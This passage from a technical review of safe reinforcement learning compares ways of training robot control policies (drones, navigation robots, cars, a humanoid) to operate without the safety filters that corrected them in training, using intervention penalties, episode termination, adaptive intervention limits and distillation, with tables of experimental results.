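where x′ and u′ are the next state and proposal and γ is the discount factor. The policy follows the slope of q_task through the filter and subtracts the slope of q_pen at the raw proposal, which bypasses the filter. The weight now also sets the scale of what a network has to learn. On the quadrotor only the higher weights gave stable training and fewer interventions, whereas the navigation task did best with a low one.

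Adding the squared correction directly to the policy's loss is simpler because it needs no second critic. This term gives the policy an exact gradient towards Φ(u) at every state in the batch, but it ignores later steps. In the example above, it is zero at 0.55 m.

The policy can also stall at the boundary. Suppose the filter limits speed to 0.5 m/s, the best speed for the task is 0.4 m/s, and the policy starts at 3 m/s. With small learning steps, each update removes a fixed fraction of the correction, so the proposed speed approaches 0.5 m/s from above without crossing it. The task critic could guide the policy below 0.5 m/s, where the filter's Jacobian is no longer zero, but the proposal never gets there. Stalling does no harm when the best safe action lies on the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues found that the policy loss worked better in the navigation task and the penalty critic worked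 better in the balancing and energy-management tasks. Training with the filter as the last layer took roughly 3 to 12 times as long as training with it in the environment, while a penalty in the reward added no measurable time.

For policies that sample their actions, Markgraf and colleagues apply the loss to the correction of the mean rather than to the correction of each sample. In the wall example, this removes the excess caution that noise caused. With the filter acting and the same 0.1 m/s of noise, the best mean becomes about 0.52 m/s at w = 10 and 0.502 at w = 100, instead of 0.48 and 0.37. The mean now overshoots slightly, and the safety margin has to absorb that overshoot once the filter is removed.

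A filter that looks ahead can make up for some of the loss's short-sightedness. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) adds an "anticipation loss" to PPO to pull a simulated four-legged robot's proposed actions towards the filtered ones. The filter uses a network that predicts whether the robot will get through a set number of future steps without a failure, so corrections can begin well before a fall. The network's errors then also affect what the policy learns, and the paper reports that longer horizons are harder to train and can make the filter too conservative. The filter stays on at deployment.

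## Violations and reward after training with an intervention penalty

Drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show that the penalty weight can determine whether a policy works at all without its filter. Their simulated Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, had five seconds to fly a figure of eight 4 m long, 1 m wide and 2 m high. The predictive filter enforced limits on position, speed (2 m/s along each axis), angles (0.5 radians) and rotation rates (2 radians per second). For each training set-up, the experimenters trained five policies with different random seeds and flew them from 100 starting states that the filter had certified as safe.

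Half of the set-ups trained with the filter and a squared penalty on its corrections. The other half trained without the filter, and three of these deducted a fixed amount from the reward at every step that broke a limit. The table gives mean returns out of 250, excluding all penalties.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no deduction | 200.2 | 222.1 |
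| No filter, 0.01 per violation | 208.3 | 229.0 |
| No filter, 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter, 1 per violation | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The policies trained at w = 0.1, 1 and 10 score within four points of each other with the filter on, but the first two can barely fly the course with it off. A drone would earn a return of 11.2 by following its path perfectly for less than a quarter of a second. An engineer who tuned w with the filter on would choose w = 1, which scores highest, and would get a policy that depends on the filter.

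The average at w = 10 also hides some bad flights, because removing the filter raised the spread of returns from 14 to 50. If that spread is a standard deviation over flights, about one flight in twenty may have earned almost nothing while the rest averaged about 222, although other patterns would fit too. At w = 100 the spread was only 19 and the mean was about 8 points lower, so w = 100 is probably the better choice for a drone that has to fly without a filter.

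None of the weights produced a policy that kept within the limits without the filter. No policy broke a limit in tests with the filter on, but policies from all eight set-ups did with it off, including those trained at w = 100. Violations were less frequent at higher w and, in the set-ups trained without a filter, at higher fixed deductions.

With the filter off, the policies trained at w = 100 earned 19.8 points (9%) less than those trained with no safety terms, compared with a 5% loss at w = 10. The tight position limits explain part of this, and the speed limit probably contributed. If the reference point follows a sine wave along the 4 m axis, its speed peaks at about 2.5 m/s, above the drone's speed limit. Training without a filter but with a deduction of 1 per violation reduced reward by a similar amount, 15.3 points.

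Training with the filter took fewer steps, but each step was slower. At w = 10, a step took five times as long as in the fastest-learning set-up without a filter. The filtered set-up passed a return of 200 in 1.8 times fewer steps, but this still took nearly three times as long. It did better on another measure, reaching 80% of its own final return in a seventh of the steps. The filter's main benefit in training was safety. Policies training without it broke a limit on 67% to 83% of steps, compared with about 0.2% for those training with it. Violations at that rate hardly matter in simulation, but they would soon destroy a real drone.

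Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie, five times per set-up. They kept the filter on, so these flights do not test whether the drone could fly safely without it. They trained the policies for these flights in a more realistic simulator, where the filter's simple model was less accurate. Even with the filter acting, policies broke a limit on 11.9% of training steps at w = 0.1, 6.3% at w = 1 and 2.7% at w = 10. When a filter lets some violations through, safety depends partly on the actions the policy proposes, and a heavier penalty seems to have improved them. The spread was about as large as the averages, so the trend is only suggestive.

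### Separating the filter from the penalty

The drone policies trained with a filter also had a penalty, so their results cannot show which of the two mattered. Yang and colleagues tested the two separately in a simulated navigation task, in which a robot that responds instantly to velocity commands must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall. They trained one policy with both the filter and the CBF-RL penalty, one with only the filter, one with only the penalty and one with neither, and tested them in 1,000 random environments. They repeated part of the experiment with randomised dynamics, adding at each step a random velocity with a standard deviation of 20% of the robot's top speed.

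| Training | Success, filter on | Success, filter off | Success, filter off, randomised dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% | 91.7% |
| Penalty alone | not reported | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Filter alone | 98.8% | 38.7% | not reported |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% | not reported |

The penalty accounts for almost all of the improvement. Adding the filter to it raised success by 0.8 percentage points. If the two policies were tested on independent samples of environments, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so it could easily be chance. With randomised dynamics, the difference is 4.1 points, about three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to the choice of test environments.

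These calculations also leave out chance variation between training runs. Two runs with different random seeds can produce different policies, and Yang and colleagues give a single success rate for each method. It would take several runs per method to show that the filter reliably adds four points when the dynamics are uncertain.

Even the best of these policies failed 7.3% of the time without its filter, compared with 1.0% with it, so the filter had been preventing about six in every seven failures. The heavy penalty may also have made the policy slower than it needed to be. Travel times would show whether it did, but success rates don't, because a robot that creeps past every obstacle counts the same as one that takes the fastest safe route.

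The policy trained with neither component is a weak baseline. Its reward function penalized a collision far less than it rewarded progress towards the goal, so training gave it little direct incentive to avoid obstacles. A larger collision penalty alone might have produced some of the increase from 51.4% to 91.9%.

An earlier highway-driving experiment, in Wang's *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (2022), used a stronger baseline. The reward function deducted 1,000 points for hitting another vehicle or leaving the road, as much as the policy earned for reaching its goal. The projection filter had barrier conditions for following distance, lane and road boundaries, and speed. The intervention penalty was proportional to the correction rather than to its square. It was 50 points for a correction as large as the car's maximum acceleration, plus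 another 50 for one as large as its maximum turning rate.

One set of tests used traffic that drones had recorded on German highways. Wang cut the recordings into 3,000 scenarios of 40 seconds, replaced one vehicle in each with the policy's car, and held out 30% of the scenarios for testing. The other set used SUMO, a traffic simulator in which the surrounding vehicles react to the policy's car. Neither of the two policies trained with the filter had an accident in either set when tested with the filter on. The next table gives the test results without the filter.

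| Traffic | Training | Collision | Off the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | No filter | 3.07% | 0.70% | 83.36% |
| Recorded | Filter alone | 29.27% | 18.85% | 47.74% |
| Recorded | Filter and penalty | 4.33% | 0.34% | 89.95% |
| Simulated | No filter | 0.89% | 0.04% | 88.01% |
| Simulated | Filter alone | 4.49% | 34.16% | 35.33% |
| Simulated | Filter and penalty | 0.77% | 0.07% | 81.75% |

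The policy trained with the filter alone clearly depended on it. In simulated traffic it left the road in a third of scenarios, probably because the filter had enforced the lane boundaries, so the policy never needed to learn to steer within them. The penalty removed nearly all of this dependence. Accidents of both kinds fell from 48% to under 5% of scenarios in recorded traffic, and from 39% to under 1% in simulated traffic.

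But the resulting policy was about as safe as the one trained without a filter. Its collision rate in recorded traffic was 4.33%, against 3.07% for the policy trained without a filter, but chance could produce that difference in about 900 test scenarios. Wang tested only the best model from each training run, so the variation between runs is again unknown. The penalty seems only to have undone the harm caused by training behind a filter. Training with the filter and penalty still has an advantage on a real car, because the policies that trained with the filter had no accidents while learning.

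The penalty's effect on task performance depended on the traffic set and on whether the filter was on. Without the filter, the penalised policy reached its goal 6.6 percentage points more often than the ordinarily trained policy in recorded traffic, but 6.3 points less often in simulated traffic. With the filter on, the penalty lowered the goal rate from 93.2% to 88.1% in recorded traffic and raised it from 68.8% to 82.4% in simulated traffic.

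### Trials on a humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues then ran policies without a filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. They had trained the policies in simulation with both the filter and the penalty, and transferred them to the robot without further training. In the obstacle trial, the robot received velocity commands that would have made it hit an obstacle. A depth camera located the obstacles, which the software treated as cylinders, and the robot changed its velocity to avoid them.

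The stair trials used a barrier function that measured the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser, the vertical face of a step. The robot climbed stairs built from wooden pallets, with 14 cm risers, and two outdoor concrete staircases of similar height. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, where a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet and stumbled.

These trials show that a policy can transfer what it learned from a penalty to a complicated real robot. Yang and colleagues don't report the number of attempts, falls or collisions, so the failure rate is unknown. Even 20 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of 14%. They also report no hardware results for policies trained with only the penalty or only the filter, so they separated the effects of the two only in simulation.

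In addition to the barrier penalty, the policy that succeeded on the high stairs was trained with a foot-clearance reward that depended on the stair ahead and a penalty on the force of the swinging foot. Either addition could help a robot lift its feet over a riser. If the comparison policy also lacked these two terms, the barrier penalty may account for only part of the difference between the policies.

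### Intervention counts with the filter on

Markgraf and colleagues tested the penalty on a wider range of tasks, but always with the filter on. The four tasks were balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor in position, steering a point-shaped robot with momentum around at least one obstacle to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the rooms at the right temperature. For each combination of task, penalty weight and algorithm, they trained seven policies and tested each on ten random seeds. The table shows the mean number of interventions per episode when the filter was part of the environment and the penalty was part of the reward.

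| Task and algorithm | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 170 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 51 | 39 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 194 | 170 | 64 | 66 | 46 |
| Quadrotor, A2C | 200 | 162 | 98 | 64 | 80 |
| Navigation, TD3 | 84 | 86 | 80 | 94 | 97 |
| Navigation, A2C | 57 | 66 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Energy, TD3 | 17 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
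| Energy, A2C | 17 | 13 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

The penalty worked as intended on the quadrotor, where the target position lies well inside the safe set. With TD3, a penalty of w = 2 cut interventions by three quarters and improved the mean return from −49.4 to −42.8. On the pendulum, TD3 had almost no interventions to remove, and the penalty only reduced the return, from −11.5 without it to −45.5 at w = 2.

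On the energy task, the penalty's effect depended heavily on the algorithm. TD3 eliminated interventions at w = 1, but its return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. A2C never quite eliminated them, but its return improved slightly, from −14.1 without a penalty to −13.4 at w = 2.

In the navigation task, heavier penalties led to more interventions and worse returns. With A2C, the return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −50.2 at w = 1, where the filter probably intervened at every step. Applying the penalty differently helped with TD3. When Markgraf and colleagues made the filter the policy's last layer and added the squared correction to the policy's loss, interventions fell from 82 to 42 per episode at w = 0.1 and the return rose from −51.3 to −26.3. That return is better than any that TD3 achieved in this task with a penalty in the reward, but the policy still depended heavily on its filter.

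The TD3 policies in the energy task at w = 1 triggered no interventions in 70 test episodes, so they would have behaved identically in those episodes without the filter. The policies could still trigger interventions in new episodes. If the 70 episodes were independent, seeing no interventions would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 4% of episodes.

Intervention counts above zero are a poor guide to residual violations because they don't reflect the size of a correction or what would have happened without it. For example, two policies might drive a robot towards a wall with a barrier rate of a = 1 per second. The first always proposes a speed 0.01 m/s above the limit. The filter corrects it at every step, perhaps 100 times in an episode, but without the filter the robot would end up at most 1 cm past the point where h = 0. The second fails to brake once and otherwise behaves perfectly.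 The filter corrects it only a few times, until it starts braking again, but without the filter the robot could hit the wall at full speed. Ranking the policies by fewest interventions would put the second, more dangerous one first.

For the same reason, a penalty that halves interventions may not halve accidents. It may remove the many small corrections near the boundary and leave the rare large ones. Testing with the filter off is the only way to find out, and the drone results show how misleading a score measured with the filter on can be.

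### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between the navigation and driving experiments comes from their different baselines. The table below compares their failure rates with the filter off. A navigation run fails if it misses its goal, and a driving run fails if the car collides or leaves the road.

| Experiment | Trained with no filter or penalty | Filter alone | Filter and penalty |
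|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, Yang and colleagues | 48.6% | 61.3% | 7.3% |
| Driving, recorded traffic, Wang | 3.8% | 48.1% | 4.7% |
| Driving, simulated traffic, Wang | 0.9% | 38.7% | 0.8% |

The right-hand columns show that a policy trained with a filter alone often fails without it, and that adding a penalty for interventions prevents most of those failures. The results for ordinary training, in the first column, differ between tasks. In navigation, where a collision reduced the reward only slightly, training with the penalty was a large improvement on ordinary training. In driving, where an accident subtracted as much reward as reaching the goal added, ordinary training had already produced a fairly safe policy.

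Differences in dynamics probably explain why dependence on the filter was so much more damaging on the drone than on the navigation robot. The robot reaches any new velocity immediately, so it can correct a slightly excessive speed at the next step. The drone can only change direction by tilting, and a few badly chosen thrusts can send it into a tumble that the filter never allowed during training.

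The weights are not comparable between experiments. On the drone, w multiplied the squared correction to four rotor thrusts, and the task reward was at most 1 per step. In the driving experiment, a correction equal to the car's maximum acceleration reduced the reward by 50 points per step of 0.04 seconds, so 20 such steps, or 0.8 seconds, would cancel the reward for reaching the goal. Markgraf and colleagues tried weights up to 2, and their results got worse as w rose. The drone's failure at w = 1 and success at w = 10 give no reason to think that a weight of 10 would have improved their navigation policies.

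Markgraf and colleagues attribute those results to a conflict between safety and the task, which was largely absent on their quadrotor. But that conflict can't fully explain the results, since Yang and colleagues used a heavy penalty in a navigation task and reached 92.7% success. Their robot had no momentum, which made it easier to control. Their penalty also stayed effective closer to the safe boundary than a squared one, and they trained in 4,096 simulated environments at once. Any of these could account for the difference, and none of the experiments varied them one at a time.

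The drone results also look worse because the two experiments define success differently. The navigation robot succeeds if it reaches its goal, even if it passes within a centimetre of an obstacle or approaches faster than the barrier condition allows. A drone flying at 2.01 m/s violates a constraint even if it hits nothing. By the drone's standard, some of the successful navigation runs would probably contain violations. If only crashes had counted as violations in the drone experiment, the policies trained at w = 100, whose average return hardly changed without the filter, might have looked nearly as safe as the navigation policies.

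## Ending the episode at an intervention or limiting how often the filter acts

A penalty weight that works on one machine may fail on another. Two methods from 2021 for training a policy to run without the filter depend less on guessing this weight. One treats an intervention as the end of the episode, so the policy loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. The other sets a limit on interventions and adjusts the weight w during training until the policy meets that limit.

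### Intervening on relative risk

SAILR, the method of Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, uses a backup filter. It needs an estimate ρ(x, u) of the risk of taking action u in state x and following the backup policy from then on. Risk here means the probability of reaching an unsafe state, discounted so that later failures count for less. The backup takes over when

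ρ(x, u) − ρ(x, backup) > η

where ρ(x, backup) is the risk if the backup acts immediately and η is a threshold.

For the wall robot with "stop" as its backup, both risks are zero when the robot proposes 2 m/s at 0.3 m from the wall. At 0.1 m, the difference between the two risks is close to 1, so the filter stops the robot.

The comparison with the backup matters when a crash is already unavoidable. Every action then has a risk near 1, so a rule based on ρ(x, u) alone would intervene at every step without preventing the crash. The relative rule lets the policy act. It also never rejects every action in a state, because the action with the lowest estimated risk cannot be riskier than the backup. Wagener and colleagues call a set of rejected actions "partial" if it has this property, which their guarantee requires.

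### An intervention as the end of the episode

The policy trains on a modified version of the task. When the filter rejects a proposed action, the training data records that action, a reward of −w, and a transition to an absorbing state with zero reward. The machine continues running under the backup, but the training data excludes those steps. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in this case PPO, can then train the policy on this data.

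When an intervention ends the episode, the robot often loses more from the missed future reward than from the penalty −w. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a robot earning 0.5 points a step gives up future reward worth about 50 points. Under a fixed penalty without termination, it would lose only w and go on earning. Termination therefore deters the robot more when it has more reward left to earn, but it backfires if rewards are negative. A robot that loses 0.1 points a step and is 50 steps from its goal would save about 4 points by triggering an intervention with a penalty of 1. Wagener and colleagues exclude this case by assuming rewards between 0 and 1.

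They prove that if the rejected set is partial, any w above zero ensures that an optimal policy never triggers the filter. As with a fixed penalty, replacing a rejected action with an accepted one avoids the penalty, and here it can only increase later reward.

If the set is not partial, a finite w can fail. Suppose one route earns 1 point and one step later leads to a state where the filter rejects everything, while the other route earns nothing. With w = 1, the first route is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 points, so the optimal policy takes it and crashes once the filter is gone. A slightly larger w would fix this. But if the dead end came 500 steps later, discounting would shrink the penalty so much that w would have to exceed 152. Penalties that large make the estimates used in training very noisy.

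### The guarantee without the filter

Suppose training finds a policy whose return in the altered task is within ε of the best possible. Take any other policy for comparison, and let κ be the discounted probability that it triggers the filter. Wagener and colleagues prove that, with the filter off,

return lost relative to the comparison policy ≤ (w + 1/(1 − γ)) κ + ε

probability of failure ≤ ρ₀ + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε/w

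where ρ₀ is the backup's estimated risk from the starting states and σ bounds how far the risk estimate can be too optimistic at each step. The proof assumes that unsafe states are permanent and earn no reward. The second bound is useful only if the backup is safe from the starting states, but the backup need not be safe everywhere. A larger w tightens the bound on failures and loosens the bound on lost return.

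A useful guarantee is hard to obtain in practice. At γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100 points, but keeping ε/w below 5 percentage points at w = 1 requires training to come within 0.05 points of the optimum, which PPO does not guarantee. One of the experiments used η = 0.08, which alone adds 8 to an upper bound on a probability and makes the bound uninformative. The theorem is more useful for identifying the conditions that must hold than for certifying a trained network.

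### Results with interventions removed

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots and present the results as learning curves, without numerical rates. A point robot earned reward for circling quickly but had to stay inside a strip narrower than the circle. Without the filter, all three versions of SAILR had better returns and safety than the three constrained-learning methods they were compared with. They also committed fewer violations in training. A half-cheetah robot earned reward for running forwards while keeping one part of its body within a height range. On this task, SAILR's returns without the filter were comparable to those of constrained policy optimization, a standard method that limits expected violations, and SAILR committed far fewer violations in training.

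One half-cheetah filter reset the robot if its height was predicted to be out of range one step ahead. It allowed no violations in training, but the resulting policies were consistently unsafe without it. Policies trained with a filter that planned 16 steps ahead were consistently safe. Wagener and colleagues think the one-step filter's rejected set was not partial, because by the time the height is about to leave its range, momentum may leave the robot no acceptable action. The reward for running fast can then outweigh a penalty that comes too late to avoid. Their tests of different penalties fit this explanation. Any nonzero penalty was enough with the planning filter, but the one-step filter needed a relatively large one.

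### What the learner misses when episodes end early

If an episode ends at the first intervention and the policy triggers the filter with 2% probability at each step, only 13% of rollouts reach step 100. The policy therefore trains little on the later parts of a task until it can do the earlier parts without an intervention. If the filter instead corrects the action and the policy receives a fixed penalty, the rollout continues and the policy trains on later states from the start of training.

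Ending the episode at an intervention deprives the learner of both future reward and data. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, separated the two effects in a simulated lunar landing task with an emergency stop. In one test they fine-tuned an existing policy towards its own behavior, with no penalty for interventions. This should have left the policy unchanged, but because a stop ended the episode, the policy learned to avoid stops above all else, and its landing success collapsed.

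Their remedy is to truncate the episode rather than terminate it. The record still ends at the stop, but the critic's target includes the estimated value of the next state, so the policy no longer loses its future reward. Training still loses the data that would have followed the stop, but this did surprisingly little harm. When false alarms were frequent enough to interrupt about 90% of successful landings, policies trained this way still landed 91% of the time in tests without the stop. At a 99% interruption rate, success fell to 61%.

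The same experiments show a weakness in training a policy only to avoid interventions. When the supervisor stopped only fast descents near the ground, these policies learned to stay away from the ground. Keeping the policy close to its original behavior solved this. Wagener and colleagues' robots have a task reward, which should discourage them from avoiding the task, though a large enough penalty for interventions could still make avoiding it worthwhile.

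Another recent method, *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), continues the rollout after an intervention. It counts the reward earned during and after a recovery, but updates the policy only on steps where the policy was in control. In three simulated locomotion tasks, the robots fell 21 to 255 times less often during training than with ordinary PPO, and earned at least as much reward. However, Daneshmand and colleagues assume that the recovery controller stays on at deployment, so the method keeps the data that ending the episode would lose, but does not make the filter redundant.

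### A limit that adjusts the weight

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a filter called a "guardian", which contains a pretrained expert driving policy, for a car in the MetaDrive simulator. If the expert policy assigns a high enough probability to the learner's proposed action, the car executes it. Otherwise the expert acts. The learner also uses the expert's actions as demonstrations, so the method, EGPO, does more than penalize the learner.

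Such a capable filter can cause worse dependence than action aliasing. When the expert drives better than the learner, an unsafe proposal doesn't merely tie with a safe one but can score higher, because the takeover improves the drive. Peng and colleagues therefore maximize task return subject to a limit C on the expected number of interventions per episode. A Lagrange multiplier, which is a penalty weight that training adjusts, turns this into

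task return − w · (interventions − C)

Training raises w while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers w when the policy is within the limit. If w only accumulates the excess, it keeps rising until interventions fall below C, and then overshoots. Peng and colleagues instead set w with a PID controller, a standard engineering method that uses the current excess, the accumulated excess and the excess's rate of change.

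Each policy trained for 200,000 steps, about 11 hours of driving, and was then tested without the guardian on 50 new scenes. The safety cost is mainly a count of collisions. All figures except the expert's are averages over five training runs.

| Policy | Return | Safety cost per episode | Reached destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 392.4 | 1.26 | 86% |
| EGPO | 388.4 | 0.56 | 85% |
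| EGPO without the PID controller | 338.8 | 0.59 | 67% |
| EGPO without the task reward | 379.9 | 0.43 | 79% |
| EGPO without the limit | 38.3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| No guardian, collisions subtracted from reward | 346.5 | 8.68 | 68% |
| No guardian, Lagrangian limit on collisions | 333.9 | 2.21 | 65% |

Without the limit, the policy learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road, where the guardian would take over. This is the most complete dependence on a filter in any of the experiments so far. With the limit, the policy matched the expert's success rate with less than half the expert's safety cost. It still averaged more than one collision every two episodes, so it was far from safe enough to drive alone.

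EGPO's 79% success rate without any task reward suggests that much of its skill comes from the expert. When Peng and colleagues used weaker experts, with success rates of 60% and 30%, the learner's return also fell. Later work on learning from takeovers, including *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) and *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), still tests the learner without a supervisor. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025), the simulated expert crashed in about 10% of episodes, so a learner could avoid every takeover and still crash regularly.

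### When the policy cannot meet the limit

Peng and colleagues set the limit C at 20 steps in an episode of up to 1,500. This allows about four seconds of expert driving, enough to cover an emergency. A policy that meets the limit may therefore still need its guardian, and is under little pressure to improve.

Setting C to zero would remove this allowance, but w would then keep rising, because exploration noise makes even a good policy occasionally propose an unsafe action. Noise already matters at C = 20. Suppose the robot near the wall may drive at up to 0.5 m/s at every step, and the noise in its proposals has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. To trigger the filter on no more than 20 of 1,500 steps, the robot must propose 0.28 m/s on average, which is 44% slower than it could safely drive without the noise.

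Peng and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the switch is so strict that the expert drives all the time. The policy then cannot reduce interventions, and w grows until it damages training. With their settings, 1,500 interventions in an episode would make w at least 7,400, while the bonus for reaching the destination is 20. A fixed w would not grow, and because the penalty would be the same for every action, it would not favor any of them.

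A multiplier also relies on a higher w leading to fewer interventions. If a higher w leads to more, as in the navigation task of Markgraf and colleagues, an automatic rule would raise w again.

### The tuning that remains

SAILR still needs a backup, a risk estimate, a threshold and a penalty. Wagener and colleagues tuned their settings by hand, choosing w = 2 for the point robot and 0.1 for the half-cheetah. Larger penalties made the half-cheetah safer without its filter but lowered its return, as the bounds suggest. Results also depended on the risk estimate. When the filter's model had half the point robot's true mass, training became unstable and violations increased. Counting closeness to the boundary as a partial failure largely fixed this.

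With EGPO, an engineer chooses C, three controller settings and the strictness of the guardian instead of w. C is at least easy to interpret, and w can adapt within each training run, which helps when runs differ widely. On Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum, A2C's interventions at w = 1 averaged 51 per episode with a standard deviation of 80, so an engineer who tuned w on a single run could easily choose badly. The controller settings matter too, since success fell from 85% to 67% without the PID controller.

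Recent work has clarified what the multiplier does, but designers still need to tune it. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) limits a projection filter's interventions and interprets w as the rate at which task performance would improve if the limit were loosened slightly. Tightening the limit can never improve the best achievable performance, so the designer still has to decide how much performance to give up. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why multipliers tend to swing. For a fixed policy, the exact solution for the multiplier is zero while the average cost is within the limit and jumps to the largest permitted value as soon as the cost exceeds it. The paper proposes a smoother response that can begin before the policy breaks the limit.

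The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that Lagrangian methods can violate their constraints during training even if the multiplier eventually settles. A limit on interventions is therefore safer to learn on a real machine than a limit on collisions, because violating it means only that the filter acts more often, not that the machine crashes.

Neither Wagener and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues compared their method with a fixed penalty in rollouts that continue after an intervention. Their results show that ending the episode or limiting interventions can greatly reduce dependence on the filter, but not that either works better than a fixed penalty with a well-chosen w.

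## Training the policy to reproduce the filter's corrected actions

Distillation trains the policy directly on the better action that the filter has already computed. An intervention penalty is only a number, so a policy trained on it has to find a better action by trial and error.

The engineer first collects states x₁ to x_N from which the machine can still stay safe. In each state, the filter takes a proposed action uᵢ and returns the nearest safe action Φ(uᵢ). Supervised learning then adjusts the policy's weights to reduce

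(1/2N) Σ ‖π(xᵢ) − Φ(uᵢ)‖²

which is half the mean squared distance between the policy's outputs and the corrected actions. The filter runs only during training.

The target is the safe action nearest to the policy's proposal, which may not be the best safe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows this for Q-learning, where projecting the highest-valued action onto the safe set can miss the best safe action. Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from the wall and proposes to move diagonally, at 1 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it. The filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged, which turns the robot off its course. If the task requires it to hold that course, 0.5 m/s in both directions would be better, but a policy that only copies the filter learns to turn.

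### Four ways to use the corrections

The simplest version filters a set of demonstrations once and then trains the policy to imitate them by behavior cloning. The policy can still be unsafe if the network cannot fit every target. Suppose two training states lie 0.3 m and 0.5 m from the wall, and the network can only output the same speed for both. The filtered targets are 0.3 and 0.5 m/s, so the least-squares fit is 0.4 m/s, which is too fast at 0.3 m. Real networks are more flexible, but they still fit thousands of states with some error. Cao and Borrelli point out that this error can fall on the unsafe side of the limit as easily as on the safe side.

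A reinforcement learning algorithm can store the corrected action in its training records instead of the proposed one. With algorithms such as TD3, this is a weak form of distillation, because the policy isn't trained to match the stored action directly. The critic learns the value of the corrected action, and the policy is trained to maximise the critic's estimates.

The third version adds the distance to the nearest safe action to the task loss:

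task loss + (w/2) ‖π(x) − Φ(π(x))‖²

The distance loss uses the filter's correction of the policy's own output as its target, so the target moves as the policy changes. Markgraf and colleagues tested such a loss alongside their penalty critic. If the safe actions form a convex set, the algorithm can treat the filter's output as a constant and doesn't have to differentiate through the filter for this term. The loss also works in states without demonstrations, since the filter supplies the target.

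The fourth version, Cao and Borrelli's method, uses the same two losses. It alternates between steps that reduce the task loss and steps that move the policy's outputs towards safe actions, rather than adding the losses together.

### Why on-policy algorithms need the original proposal

Storing the corrected action suits some learning algorithms much better than others. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO and A2C, assume that the current policy chose every action in the data. They make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. The size and direction of the change depend on the score, which is the derivative of the log-probability of the action. For normally distributed proposals with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score with respect to the mean is

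(u − μ)/σ²

Suppose a policy proposes 1 m/s on average at 0.5 m from the wall, with σ = 0.1 m/s, and the filter reduces nearly every proposal to 0.5 m/s. If the algorithm stores the proposals, their scores scatter around zero and the updates roughly cancel, which is action aliasing again. If it stores the corrected action, the score is (0.5 − 1)/0.01 = −50 every time.

The algorithm multiplies the score by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected. Here every proposal has the same outcome, so the true advantage is zero and the estimate contains only error. A positive error pushes the mean hard towards 0.5 m/s and a negative one pushes it just as hard towards higher speeds, so the direction of learning is unrelated to safety.

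PPO also stops reinforcing corrected actions almost immediately, even when the update moves the policy in the right direction. It divides the probability of each stored action under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and stops reinforcing the action once this ratio has risen by a set amount, which was 10% in the quadrotor benchmark of Krasowski and colleagues. Lowering the policy's mean from 1 to 0.99 m/s raises the ratio by about 10% for a typical proposal of 0.9 m/s, but by 64% for the corrected action of 0.5 m/s.

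Gros and colleagues prove that the gradient is unbiased if the algorithm computes the score from the proposed action and the advantage from the executed one. They don't use the filtered policy's score because projection concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe set, where the policy no longer has an ordinary probability density.

Off-policy algorithms, such as TD3, SAC and DQN, can learn from actions that another policy chose. A record that driving at 0.5 m/s brought the robot 5 cm closer to the wall is true whether the policy or the filter chose the speed. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore write that off-policy algorithms may store the filter's corrected action and treat the filter as an expert, whereas on-policy algorithms must store the action the policy proposed.

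Krasowski and colleagues' results on a simulated quadrotor largely fit this account. They used a projection filter in both training and testing, and trained each algorithm ten times. The table shows the share of test steps on which the filter intervened and the mean reward.

| Algorithm | Interventions, proposal stored | Interventions, correction stored | Reward, proposal stored | Reward, correction stored |
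|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions (on-policy) | 47% | 68% | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| PPO, discrete actions (on-policy) | 46% | 74% | −0.34 | −0.44 |
| TD3 (off-policy) | 26% | 28% | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| SAC (off-policy) | 52% | 49% | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| DQN (off-policy) | 12% | 0% | −0.09 | −0.06 |

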